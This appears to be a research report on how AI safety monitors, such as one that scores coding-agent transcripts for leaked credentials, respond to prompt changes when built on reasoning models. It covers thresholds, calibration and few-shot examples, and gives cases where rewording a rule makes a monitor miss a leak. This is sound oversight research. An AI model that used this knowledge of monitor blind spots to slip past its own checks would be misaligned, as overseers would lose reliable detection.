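# Prompt sensitivity of safety monitors built on reasoning models

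## Monitors, prompts and reasoning models

A safety monitor is a model that reads text or actions from a user or another model and labels or scores them for a stated problem. Some developers train a special classifier for this. Martin and Roger (2026) note in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* that it is also common to prompt a general language model. The prompt then has to specify everything the monitor should look for.

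Apollo Research, which builds and tests monitors for AI agents, published the full prompt of a monitor for leaked passwords and keys in *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026). The prompt is about 280 lines long. After a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code for a user) finishes a session, a second model reads the transcript and scores it for exposed credentials from 1 (no risk) to 10 (catastrophe).

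The prompt first defines the problem as writing a live key into source code, printing it to a log, or leaving it in a file that others can open. It then lists acceptable practices and edge cases. The rubric, which defines each score, is a table of ten rows ordered by how many people could access the credential. An agent that reads its keys from an environment variable scores 1, a key that has appeared in the conversation and so sits in the AI provider's logs scores 5, and a production key in a public code repository scores 9. In the reasoning steps, the model has to summarise the context, separate the agent's actions from the user's, list and assess every credential, and only then choose a score. The output format specifies where the reasoning goes and which tags surround the score, so that a program can read it.

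The last part of the prompt is a solved case in which an agent copies a live payment key into three places. It gives the case a score of 8 and explains why the score is not 7 or 9. Solved cases are called few-shot examples, and a prompt without any is called zero-shot. The parts of the prompt overlap, because the solved case also shows the format and the reasoning steps in use. An experimenter who deletes it therefore also removes some of the guidance on both.

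Much of the standard advice on writing these parts of the prompt comes from work on models that answered without reasoning first. Monitors increasingly run on models that reason before answering, and whether the advice also applies to them is an empirical question.

### Kinds of model

A base model has learned only to continue text. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) calls it "a pure next-token predictor" and says it may not keep to an answer format even when the prompt shows examples of it. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow instructions, and it answers without a separate reasoning phase. A reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), to write out reasoning before it answers.

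Native reasoning is the reasoning a model produces because of its training, while prompted reasoning is step-by-step analysis that the prompt tells it to write in its visible output. The credentials prompt includes an instruction to produce prompted reasoning. Apollo Research switched native reasoning off by default to keep the two from mixing, since a model with both on reasons twice.

Many current models have a setting that controls native reasoning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers built this setting into Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They took a model that already reasoned and fine-tuned it on examples with and without reasoning. A flag in the prompt marked the type of example, and the examples without reasoning kept an empty reasoning block before the answer. The model can also answer after its reasoning is cut short, which makes it possible to set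 a reasoning budget. *HRBench* (2026) accordingly defines a thinking mode as a control on how many tokens (word pieces) of reasoning the model may write before it answers.

"Base model" has several meanings in this literature. *AMTFV* (2026) applies the term to GPT-5.4-Mini, a finished commercial product, to describe what the versions with and without reasoning have in common. *JudgeLRM* (2025), which trains models to judge answers, uses it for the model that training started from, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other writers use it for any model that does not reason. From here on, this report uses it to mean a model trained only to continue text. The distinction matters because turning such a model into a reasoning model usually adds both instruction-following and reasoning, and either could change how the model responds to a prompt.

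### Two senses of prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers or accuracy change when the prompt changes but the task stays the same. Researchers measure it in two different ways.

The first keeps the meaning of the prompt fixed. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, took prompts that differed only in such things as separators, spacing and capital letters, and defined the spread as the best accuracy minus the worst:

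spread = max m(pᵢ, D) − min m(pᵢ, D)

Here the pᵢ are prompts with the same meaning, D is the set of cases and m is accuracy. The median spread in their main experiment was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest spread they found for one model, LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

The spread in accuracy across wordings can miss much of a monitor's prompt sensitivity. Two wordings may each label 80% of cases correctly and still disagree on up to 40% of them, if their mistakes fall on different cases. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that this is close to the normal situation. A wording was rarely best or worst across all cases, and the interaction between wording and individual case accounted for 54% of the variability per case. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, examined how combinations of words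 in a question push the model towards or away from the correct option. Most of the important combinations changed their effect sharply under a trivial edit to the prompt even where the final answer stayed the same, so a test that compares only final labels would miss that sensitivity.

The second measure adds or removes a part of the prompt, say the rubric, and takes the difference:

effect of part c = m(prompt with c) − m(prompt without c)

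A large value here isn't a defect, because a monitor that gave the same scores with any rubric would be useless to someone who wants to change the policy. A model can also be robust in one sense and not in the other; for instance, its scores might barely change with different punctuation but depend heavily on a worked example. Results about rewording therefore don't show whether examples or long instructions still help.

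### Scores, thresholds and errors

The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any case that scores at or above it. The ten invented transcripts below have reference scores that follow the credentials rubric, and scores from one model under two prompts. The threshold is 7, and bold marks a flagged case.

| Transcript | Reference | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Key read from an environment variable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
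| 2. Placeholder in place of a key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Key in a throwaway test container | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Key in a protected local settings file | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Key in a temporary file, clean-up unclear | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Key printed in the agent's reply | 5 | **7** | 5 |
| 7. Production key in a repository open to all staff | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 8. Administrator keys in shared build logs | 8 | **8** | 6 |
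| 9. Database password in a repository and in staff chat | 8 | **9** | **7** |
| 10. Production key in a public repository | 9 | **9** | **7** |

A case counts as harmful if its reference score is 7 or more, which makes four cases harmful and six harmless. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. It is 75% under prompt A (three of four) and 50% under prompt B (two of four). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. It is about 17% under prompt A (one of six) and 0% under prompt B.

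Calibration error is the average distance between the monitor's scores and the reference scores. The ten distances sum to 5 under prompt A and 10 under prompt B, so the errors are 0.5 and 1.0 points. (Elsewhere, the term often means the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.) Rank correlation measures only how closely the monitor's ordering of the cases matches the reference ordering, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It is 0.98 for both prompts because the monitor orders the ten cases identically under each, including ties. Under both prompts, it mistakenly ranks transcript 6 above transcript 7.

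So the two prompts rank the cases the same way, but if an operator switches from A to B without changing the threshold, the monitor flags different cases and misses a leak that A catches. An operator who notices can easily fix this by lowering the threshold to 5, where B flags exactly the cases that A flags at 7.

The appropriate measure depends on how the scores will be used. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives two examples. Picking out the worst 50 transcripts requires only a ranking, while sending every transcript that scores above 8 to a reviewer requires accurate scores. Accuracy is relative to the reference, so calibration error here measures agreement with the chain of several language models that Apollo Research used to produce its reference scores. These models were given the fault that Apollo Research had planted in each transcript,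 and the chain was revised until it matched staff judgement in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, removes the choice of threshold from the comparison. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) report this measure in *Reasoning's Razor*. They tighten the threshold until the monitor flags at most 1% of harmless cases, then count how many harmful ones it still catches. With only six harmless cases, a 1% limit allows no false alarms, and both prompts above reach 75% recall. The measure depends only on how the monitor ranks the cases, so it does not reflect the kind of shift that separates A from B.

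Monitors can produce scores in different ways. Martin and Roger use the probability that the model's single-token answer is "1" when it answers without reasoning, but have it state a number from 0 to 100 when it reasons first. They do this because the reasoning usually determines the answer, so the probability of the answer token no longer reflects the model's confidence. A comparison of monitors with and without reasoning may therefore also reflect the difference between the two scoring methods.

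### Three comparisons

Testing whether reasoning changes the effect of a prompt requires trying at least two prompts both with and without reasoning. Suppose adding an example raises accuracy from 70% to 80% in a model without reasoning, and from 94% to 95% in a model with it. The second model is the better monitor, but the added example improved its accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 10 for the first. These gains are hard to compare directly, because a model at 94% can gain at most 6 points. If the models also differ in other ways, reasoning may not explain the difference in gains.

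Comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning monitors often use two different products. This is the right comparison for an operator deciding whether to replace a monitor's model, but it is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the products also differ in size, training data and much else. In one of Apollo Research's transcripts, an agent had committed a website token of a type that is public by design, and the reference score was 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, Claude Opus 4.8 gave 3, GPT-5.4 gave 5, GPT-5.5 gave 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave 8, all with native reasoning on a high setting. Since reasoning models can differ by seven points out of ten on one case, a gap between a reasoning product and another product can't be attributed to reasoning without more evidence.

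Running one model with reasoning on and then off removes most of these differences. The weights stay the same, and in the Apollo Research study every model scored the same transcripts under both settings, so a change in score reflects the setting. This comparison isolates the effect of writing out reasoning before the answer, but not the effect of reasoning training, which the model has been through in both conditions. If that training has changed how a model processes examples or long instructions, the change may well persist with reasoning off.

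Models may also continue to reason in their visible answers when reasoning is turned off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 models mathematics and science questions with reasoning off, and a judge model detected reasoning in the visible part of 92–100% of the answers. Reasoning cannot be turned off fully in two of the Gemini models that Apollo Research tested, so the measured effect for them is a lower bound. A monitor that can output only a label cannot reason in its visible answer. Chegini and colleagues ensured this by placing an empty reasoning block at the start of the output and reading the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" directly.

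But Qwen3 was trained with empty blocks, and a model that always reasons may not have been. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used an empty block with Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, and called the intervention out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training. Accuracy fell by 18% on school arithmetic problems and by 32% on geometry. Some of that loss may come from the unfamiliar format, but the experiment can't show how much.

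Only a comparison of the same model before and after reasoning training can isolate the effect of that training. This is the rarest of the three comparisons because it requires both checkpoints (saved states of the model), and developers often publish only the later one. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3* that Qwen3 32B has open weights but no released base model. The main exception is their own Olmo 3 family, for which the Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of training.

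Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and Olmo 3 Think reasons first, but both have had some reasoning training, because Instruct is trained from an early checkpoint of Think, as Karouzos and colleagues point out. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) uses the 32-billion-parameter versions of this pair as a controlled comparison on the grounds that they share a base model. It does the same with two Qwen3 models, but their listed names give total sizes of 80 and 30 billion parameters, so either one name is wrong or the two models have no common base.

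The Olmo 3 base model and Olmo 3 RL-Zero are one cleaner pair, because they differ only in reinforcement learning (RL). *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also compares models before and after RL, but its "before" models had already learned to reason through distillation, which is training on another model's written reasoning. Its design therefore isolates the effect of RL but doesn't cover how models first learn to reason.

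RL and distillation may change a model in different ways. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, had base models write the answers and steered their internal activity towards a reasoning behaviour, such as checking a result, at points where the trained model would have used it. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76% of the gap to models trained purely by RL, but only 11% of the gap to distilled models. Comparing a model before and after one kind of training is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the other. The base model may also have been trained on reasoning already. The last stages of training for the Olmo 3 base model, for example, deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare it for later training.

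## Why reasoning training might change the effect of a prompt

### What examples do for a base model

A base model only continues text, so its prompt has to look like the start of a document in which the answer comes next. After a single transcript from a coding agent, the next words could be more of the transcript, a colleague's comment or a bug report. If the prompt instead shows three transcripts, each followed by "Label: leak" or "Label: no leak", and then a fourth, a label is by far the most likely continuation. This is in-context learning, in which the model does a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights.

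Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat it as a guess about which task is under way. In their theory every training document has a hidden concept. A short biography, for instance, moves from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far, and its output is an average over the concepts that might apply:

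p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts c of p(c | prompt) × p(output | prompt, c)

Examples change the first factor. Suppose the right concept starts at odds of 1 to 100 and makes each example four times as likely as the other concepts do. Five examples bring the odds to about 10 to 1. Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of training text, that enough examples drive the weight of every other concept to zero if the concepts are distinct enough. Researchers dispute whether large models work this way. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) surveys several later theories of the same kind, while *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate a property that any Bayesian learner must have.

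To test what the examples in a prompt contribute, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples each on classification and multiple-choice tasks, including hate speech detection. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered accuracy by only 0–5 points. Using text from an unrelated source in the examples lowered it by 3–16 points for most of the models. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5–16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Examples that didn't pair text with labels were about as useful as no examples.

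So the examples mostly showed the models what kind of text to expect, which labels exist and how to lay out the answer. The models already knew how to tell a hateful post from a harmless one. There were exceptions, such as a set of financial news on which random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also warn that examples may not work for a task whose rule the model has not already learned, and applying an operator's own policy on credentials could easily be such a task.

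The pattern persists in newer models. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), Kwon, Koh and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen-3.5-9B, earlier attempts at programming problems with a score for each. True scores helped more than both flipped and random scores in only 14 of 360 model-problem pairs. Shuffled or corrupted attempts worked about as well as real ones, and only attempts at irrelevant tasks did worse.

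### How reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason

An instruction-tuned model can get the task, the labels and the format from a plain instruction, which already makes some of this work redundant. Reasoning training goes further. The best-known published recipe is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its simplest model, R1-Zero, started as a base model and learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone:

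1. A program inserts a question into a fixed template. The template describes an assistant that first thinks and then answers, and it asks for each part inside its own tags. It contains no solved examples.
2. The model writes 16 outputs for the question, each with its own reasoning and answer.
3. A program scores each output. It checks a mathematical answer against the known solution or runs code against tests, and adds a reward of equal weight for correct use of the tags.
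4. The training algorithm compares each output with the others for the same question. The advantage of output i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 rewards.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become likelier and the rest become less likely.

Suppose that all 16 outputs use the tags properly and 4 have the right answer. Each of the 4 gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other 12 gets about −0.58. The format reward cancels out because every output earned it. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The advantage applies to the whole output, so training reinforces a useless step in a successful chain of reasoning as much as the step that solved the problem.

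R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training rounds of 32 questions each. Other developers copied the training method closely. Nearly all the replications listed in the table in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rewards for accuracy, format or both.

### What the reward leaves out

The prompts in this procedure contain no worked examples or long policies with exceptions, so nothing in it depends on how the model handles them. The template also never varies, so the procedure doesn't reinforce sensible responses to other templates.

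A skill that earns no reward does not necessarily fade, though. The finished DeepSeek-R1 was trained in several stages, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised accuracy on AIME from 59.0% to 74.0% but had almost no effect on the following of short instructions. The score on IF-Eval, which tests short instructions that a program can check, went from 71.7 to 72.0. It reached 83.3 only after further fine-tuning on broader data and a second round of reinforcement learning, which included general instructions in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Finished products also get some training in following instructions, so reinforcement learning on reasoning alone describes R1-Zero better than it describes a commercial monitor's model.

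There is more direct evidence that models learn to disregard instructions that don't affect the reward. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model with 13 templates, some of which asked for a checking step in its own tags. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model largely ignored these requests and reasoned in free form. When they also rewarded the format that each template asked for, the model complied, and its accuracy was similar under all the templates they tested.

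Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* that training on one template gives the same reward to a model that follows whatever format the prompt requests and a model that always uses the training format. The two differ only when a user asks for another format. Tang and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning, on the usual template and on reworded ones. Rewording made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score across seven benchmarks before the training, but lowered it by about 2.9 points afterward. Training on five templates reduced the drop to about 1.1 points. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B dropped about 1.3 points after training on a single template, but Tang and colleagues treat differences below roughly 1.5 points as inconclusive.

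Training on a single template doesn't always make a model brittle. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that all 12 models it tested varied less across rewordings after fine-tuning on one template to draw numbers from a stated distribution. The task was not reasoning, so the result shows only that narrow prompts can teach a general skill. The type of reward also seems to matter. In *RLPR* (2025), one choice of training template lowered a rival method's score by 8 points but did not affect RLPR's own method.

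### Training with long prompts and with examples

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, compared a short training prompt, similar to DeepSeek's, with a long one in reinforcement learning on two Qwen2.5 base models. The long prompt described how to reason: analyse the question, verify each step, go back to earlier ones, and use phrases such as "wait" and "double check". The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with the long prompt, perhaps because it was too small to follow it. The 7-billion-parameter model reached similar accuracy with either prompt, but its responses were shorter with the long one.

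For the larger model, a page of advice on reasoning saved tokens but did not improve accuracy. This makes sense if a model learns the same habits from being rewarded for correct answers. But a monitor's rubric also contains information that a model cannot learn from practising mathematics, such as the score an operator gives to each kind of leak. The experiment is therefore relevant to the part of the credentials prompt that lists reasoning steps, but hardly at all to its table of scores.

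In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) added solved examples to the training prompts and then phased them out. They wanted to help with tasks so hard that the model almost never succeeds by itself, where all the advantages would be zero. At the start, each prompt had a 50% chance of opening with two solved examples. That chance fell steadily to zero over 500 steps, and the final test prompts contained no examples.

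Training with temporary examples worked in all ten combinations of two small models and five puzzle tasks. On sorting words, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1% before training and 9% when the prompt included examples. It reached 53% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 76% after training with the temporary examples. The rewards during training did not collapse as the examples disappeared. Results were mixed with a different training algorithm. Three tasks improved by 26–47 points, but accuracy at manipulating matrices fell from about 9% to 2%.

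So training can store in the weights what a model would otherwise learn from an example, and the prompt then no longer needs to include it. This holds only for tasks in the training set, which will rarely include applying an operator's private rule. The study also can't show whether examples at test time would have helped the trained models further.

### Reasoning as a step between prompt and answer

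Once a model writes reasoning before its answer, the probability of an answer has the same form as in the theory of Xie and colleagues, with written reasoning in place of hidden concepts:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over reasoning z of p(z | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, z)

z stands for any text the model might write before answering. Changing the prompt can change the first factor, by making some lines of reasoning more likely, or the second, by changing the answer that follows from the same reasoning.

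Take the earlier transcript with a production key in a repository open to all staff, which the monitor should flag. To keep the sum short, group the possible reasoning into two kinds: reasoning that finds a leak, with probability q, and reasoning that finds none. If the monitor flags the case with probability a after the first kind and b after the second, then

p(flag) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Under the original prompt, the monitor must flag any key that "people who do not need it" can read, and answer "flag" or "pass". One edit keeps the rule but changes the answer to "true" or "false" in a data field. Another keeps the answer format but replaces "people who do not need it" with "unauthorised people", which the person making the edit believes means the same thing. All the numbers in this example are invented.

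| Prompt | q | a | b | p(flag) with reasoning | p(flag) without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| New format | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Reworded rule | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Without reasoning, the new format changes the likelier label from "flag" to "pass" because it directly affects the only token the model produces. With reasoning, the model still works out that hundreds of people can read the key before answering in the requested format, and the probability of "flag" drops by only 0.03.

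The reworded rule has the opposite pattern. Without reasoning, the model responds to a general impression of a key in the wrong place and still leans towards flagging the case. With reasoning, it usually argues that the company has authorised all staff to use the repository, so nobody unauthorised can read the key. After writing this, it passes the case. A change in q alone moves p(flag) by (a − b) times that change, here 0.93 × 0.70 = 0.65. Reasoning that reaches a clear conclusion makes a − b large, so the monitor becomes less sensitive to edits that don't change how it reads the rule and more sensitive to edits that do.

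The formula holds for any model that writes text before its answer, whether or not that text causes the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding only final answers does not ensure that the reasoning affects them. On some tasks, the trained model's reasoning had little influence on its answer, and training without reasoning improved accuracy about as much. Then a and b are nearly equal, and the reasoning absorbs none of the prompt's effect. A monitor that can recognise a leak without reasoning might well behave like this.

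### Four hypotheses and a rival explanation

The arguments so far suggest four predictions. All are hypotheses, and some of the evidence already points the other way.

Examples that only show the labels, the format or a familiar task should help a model less after reasoning training. Examples that settle an unclear rule should remain useful, since they change q. They could even become more useful, because *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) suggests that written reasoning gives models another way to use patterns from the prompt. This hypothesis predicts a smaller benefit, not harm, so it does not fully account for DeepSeek's warning that examples consistently made its R1 model worse. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL was as accurate with examples as the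 instruction-tuned version, which is evidence against a general loss of the ability to use examples.

The two mechanisms should have opposite effects on sensitivity to wording. Writing out reasoning should make the model less sensitive to changes of format, while training on a single template may make it more sensitive. Turning reasoning on and off in one model would reveal only the first effect. Edits that change how the model interprets a rule should change its labels at least as much with reasoning on as with it off.

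The effect of a prompt's length should depend on what the extra text contains. Deleting the list of reasoning steps from the credentials prompt should barely change a reasoning model's scores, but deleting the table that defines the scores should change them a great deal. This prediction would be wrong if deleting the steps changed a reasoning model's scores as much as it changes an instruction-tuned model's.

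The monitor's confidence after reasoning should move towards the extremes. In the last row of the table, the monitor flags the case in about a quarter of runs, but in any single run the probability of a flag after the reasoning is either 0.98 or 0.05. The monitor's uncertainty would show up only as disagreement between repeated runs. Moving the threshold would also change fewer decisions, because few cases would score near it.

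Stronger models of any kind may need less prompting, which could be a simpler explanation for much of this. Reasoning models tend to be newer and better trained, and a model that already understands the task has less to gain from an example. Some of the training evidence fits this explanation at least as well. Chen and colleagues gave both of their models the same kind of reasoning training, and only the smaller one did worse with the long prompt. In the study by Tang and colleagues, rewording caused a smaller loss in the newer model.

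The two explanations lead to different predictions for models of equal ability. If only general strength matters, an instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model with the same zero-shot accuracy should gain equally from an added example. If reasoning itself matters, the reasoning model should gain less from examples that only show the format. General strength also gives no reason to expect a reworded rule to change a model's labels more with reasoning on than off.

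## Experiments that add worked examples

An early warning about worked examples came from medicine. Microsoft researchers had developed Medprompt, a method that finds solved questions similar to the one being asked, adds them to the prompt with explanations from GPT-4, and takes a majority vote over several runs. With Medprompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical licensing questions. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) then tested the method's parts separately on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

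With no examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA. Five examples lowered its score significantly, while a more detailed task description raised it slightly. On the other medical benchmarks, examples generally made no difference or lowered its scores. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, but they did not test this. They also note that o1-preview may have reached the limit set by MedQA's labelling errors. If so, examples could lower its score but not raise it.

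DeepSeek then warned in 2025 that examples made R1 perform worse, and it tested R1 without them, even on benchmarks that normally include them. Neither report shows which feature of the examples caused the harm, and examples can differ considerably in what they contain.

### Three kinds of example

A full reasoning trace shows a problem, the working and the answer. It mainly demonstrates a method, which a reasoning model has usually already learned.

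A labelled case contains only an input and its label. A clear instruction could convey most of the same information, such as the set of labels and the answer format.

A borderline example shows which label the operator chose for a case that could almost have received another. It may include a reason, as the solved case in Apollo Research's credentials prompt does. It can contain a decision that appears nowhere else in the prompt.

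One example can serve all three purposes at once. The distinction still matters because the main experiments on reasoning models used full reasoning traces for mathematics and science questions, while a monitor is more likely to need labelled and borderline cases.

### Reasoning traces that lower accuracy

Older benchmarks contain short solutions written for weaker models, so a reasoning model might do worse when shown them because they are poor examples. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by using long, high-quality traces from DeepSeek-R1 as examples. They tested three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and two models distilled from R1, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The questions came from AIME 2025 and from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. For each question, a search tool found the most similar problems among 114,000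 solved ones and added them to the prompt.

Accuracy fell in all five models on both benchmarks, and fell further with more examples. On AIME, it dropped by roughly 6–16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA, it dropped by 1–5% with one example and 4–8% with three. The distilled models had learned to reason from R1's traces, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

Wang and colleagues describe the process with the same two factors as the formula for reasoning in the previous chapter, except that the examples D now appear in both:

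p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Here x is the new question, z is the reasoning, and y is the answer. Examples can therefore mislead the model both when it reasons and when it answers.

The models' outputs showed two kinds of failure. One is copying from an example that looks similar. In one case, the task in the example was to make two four-digit numbers from the digits 1–8 with the smallest possible difference. The new question also used the digits 1–8 but was about divisibility by 22. The model carried over the approach of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18, and did not account for what divisibility requires.

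In the other failure, the model doesn't transfer a strategy that would have worked. An example solved a seating problem by listing every forbidden pair of neighbours. In the new problem, about 16 chairs, no chosen chair could have chosen chairs on both sides, so the model should have listed the forbidden triples. Instead, it skipped the listing and banned all adjacent pairs, which changed the problem.

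One test separates the two factors in the formula. The model reasons with an example in the prompt, and the experimenter then deletes the example before the model answers from the question and its own reasoning. Deleting the example recovered some of the lost accuracy, so examples do some of their harm when the model answers. Accuracy was still lower than without examples, which suggests that they also made the reasoning worse.

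### Turning examples into advice

The full repair, called Insight-to-Solve or I2S, keeps the example away from the final answer altogether:

1. The model compares the example's question with the new one and writes down the similarities and differences.
2. It uses this comparison and the example's solution to write advice on which techniques should carry over.
3. It solves the new question from the advice alone, without the example's solution.

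A longer version, I2S+, then has the model suggest corrections to its reasoning, review them and apply the best one, for up to three rounds.

Both versions beat answering without examples on AIME and GPQA, but they also use more computation. A model can also use more computation without examples, by answering several times and taking the most common answer. Wang and colleagues tested this alternative too. They compared I2S, which processes the question three times, with a majority vote over three answers, and I2S+ with a vote over 32. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025 in percent.

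| Model | Single answer | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

On AIME 2025, I2S scores 1.3–2.7 points higher than a vote of three, which is only two to four more correct answers out of 150 (30 questions, five runs each). On GPQA, the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other. I2S+ scores lower than a vote of 32 on AIME and up to 2.7 points higher on GPQA for two of the three models. Most of the improvement over a single answer therefore seems to come from extra computation. The examples seem to add little, although the repair does stop them from doing harm.

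I2S also raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, an instruction-tuned model, from 34% to 48%, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, gained only 2.7 points. I2S prompts a model to compare, plan and then solve, which is a form of reasoning, so the larger gain for the model without native reasoning is unsurprising.

### One example against several

In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested seven open reasoning models, five of them distilled from R1, on six sets of mathematics problems. Each model answered with a plain prompt, with "Let's think step by step" added, and with five short worked solutions added. The two additions raised accuracy in 72% of cases.

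Ge and colleagues also varied the number of examples on AIME 2024, again a test of 30 questions:

| Model | No examples | One | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 3.3% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| R1-7B | 6.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| R1-14B | 6.7% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| R1-32B | 10.0% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 43.3% |

A single example gave the best result for every model, though the 7-billion-parameter model did equally well with four. Examples also reduced what Ge and colleagues call excessive reflection, which they measured by counting phrases such as "Wait". The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 414 reflections per AIME question without examples and fewer than three with five examples.

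The score of 6.7% on AIME 2024 without examples suggests that something went wrong with the plain prompt, since Wang and colleagues measured 42% on AIME 2025 for the same 7-billion-parameter model without examples, and 50% for the 14-billion one. Ge and colleagues used a bare template with "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it, and always took the model's most likely next token. Some outputs contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. Others contained hundreds of reflections, which looks more like the model was stuck in a loop than checking its work.

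If so, the example mostly fixed a failing prompt by showing the model that a worked solution belongs after "Answer:" and that the solution ends. The results for R1-8B fit this reading. This model, distilled into Llama, used a slightly different template and had by far the best scores without examples on the two hardest tests. Five examples lowered its score from 36.7% to 23.3% on AIME and from 62.5% to 50.0% on AMC 2023, another competition.

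The study is therefore good evidence that an example can repair a bad format, even for a reasoning model, but weak evidence that examples improve reasoning when the prompt already works. If a monitor gives malformed or endless answers, adding one example might well fix it, but correcting the template could work equally well.

### Strong models without reasoning training

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested only instruction-tuned models, on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. After they corrected an error in scoring, prompts without worked examples did at least as well as prompts with them in most comparisons. Examples had seemed to help at first because the scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, and models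 given no examples often wrote something after the box.

The same artefact could easily arise with a monitor. If a program reads the score from between two tags and the model sometimes writes it elsewhere, adding an example that shows the correct placement will raise measured accuracy without changing the model's judgements.

Better examples didn't help much. Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of selecting them, and also tried solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and a stronger Qwen model, which occasionally beat the prompt without examples by a small margin. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference to accuracy. But older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B gained significantly from examples.

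Adding worked examples can change which questions a model gets wrong with almost no effect on its accuracy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' checks, LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors on the 1,319 arithmetic questions without examples and 182 with eight. The examples turned 92 wrong answers into right ones and 91 right answers into wrong ones, so about 14% of the questions changed status. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that strong models tend to ignore examples is therefore too strong. A monitor affected in the same way would raise different alerts with and without the examples.

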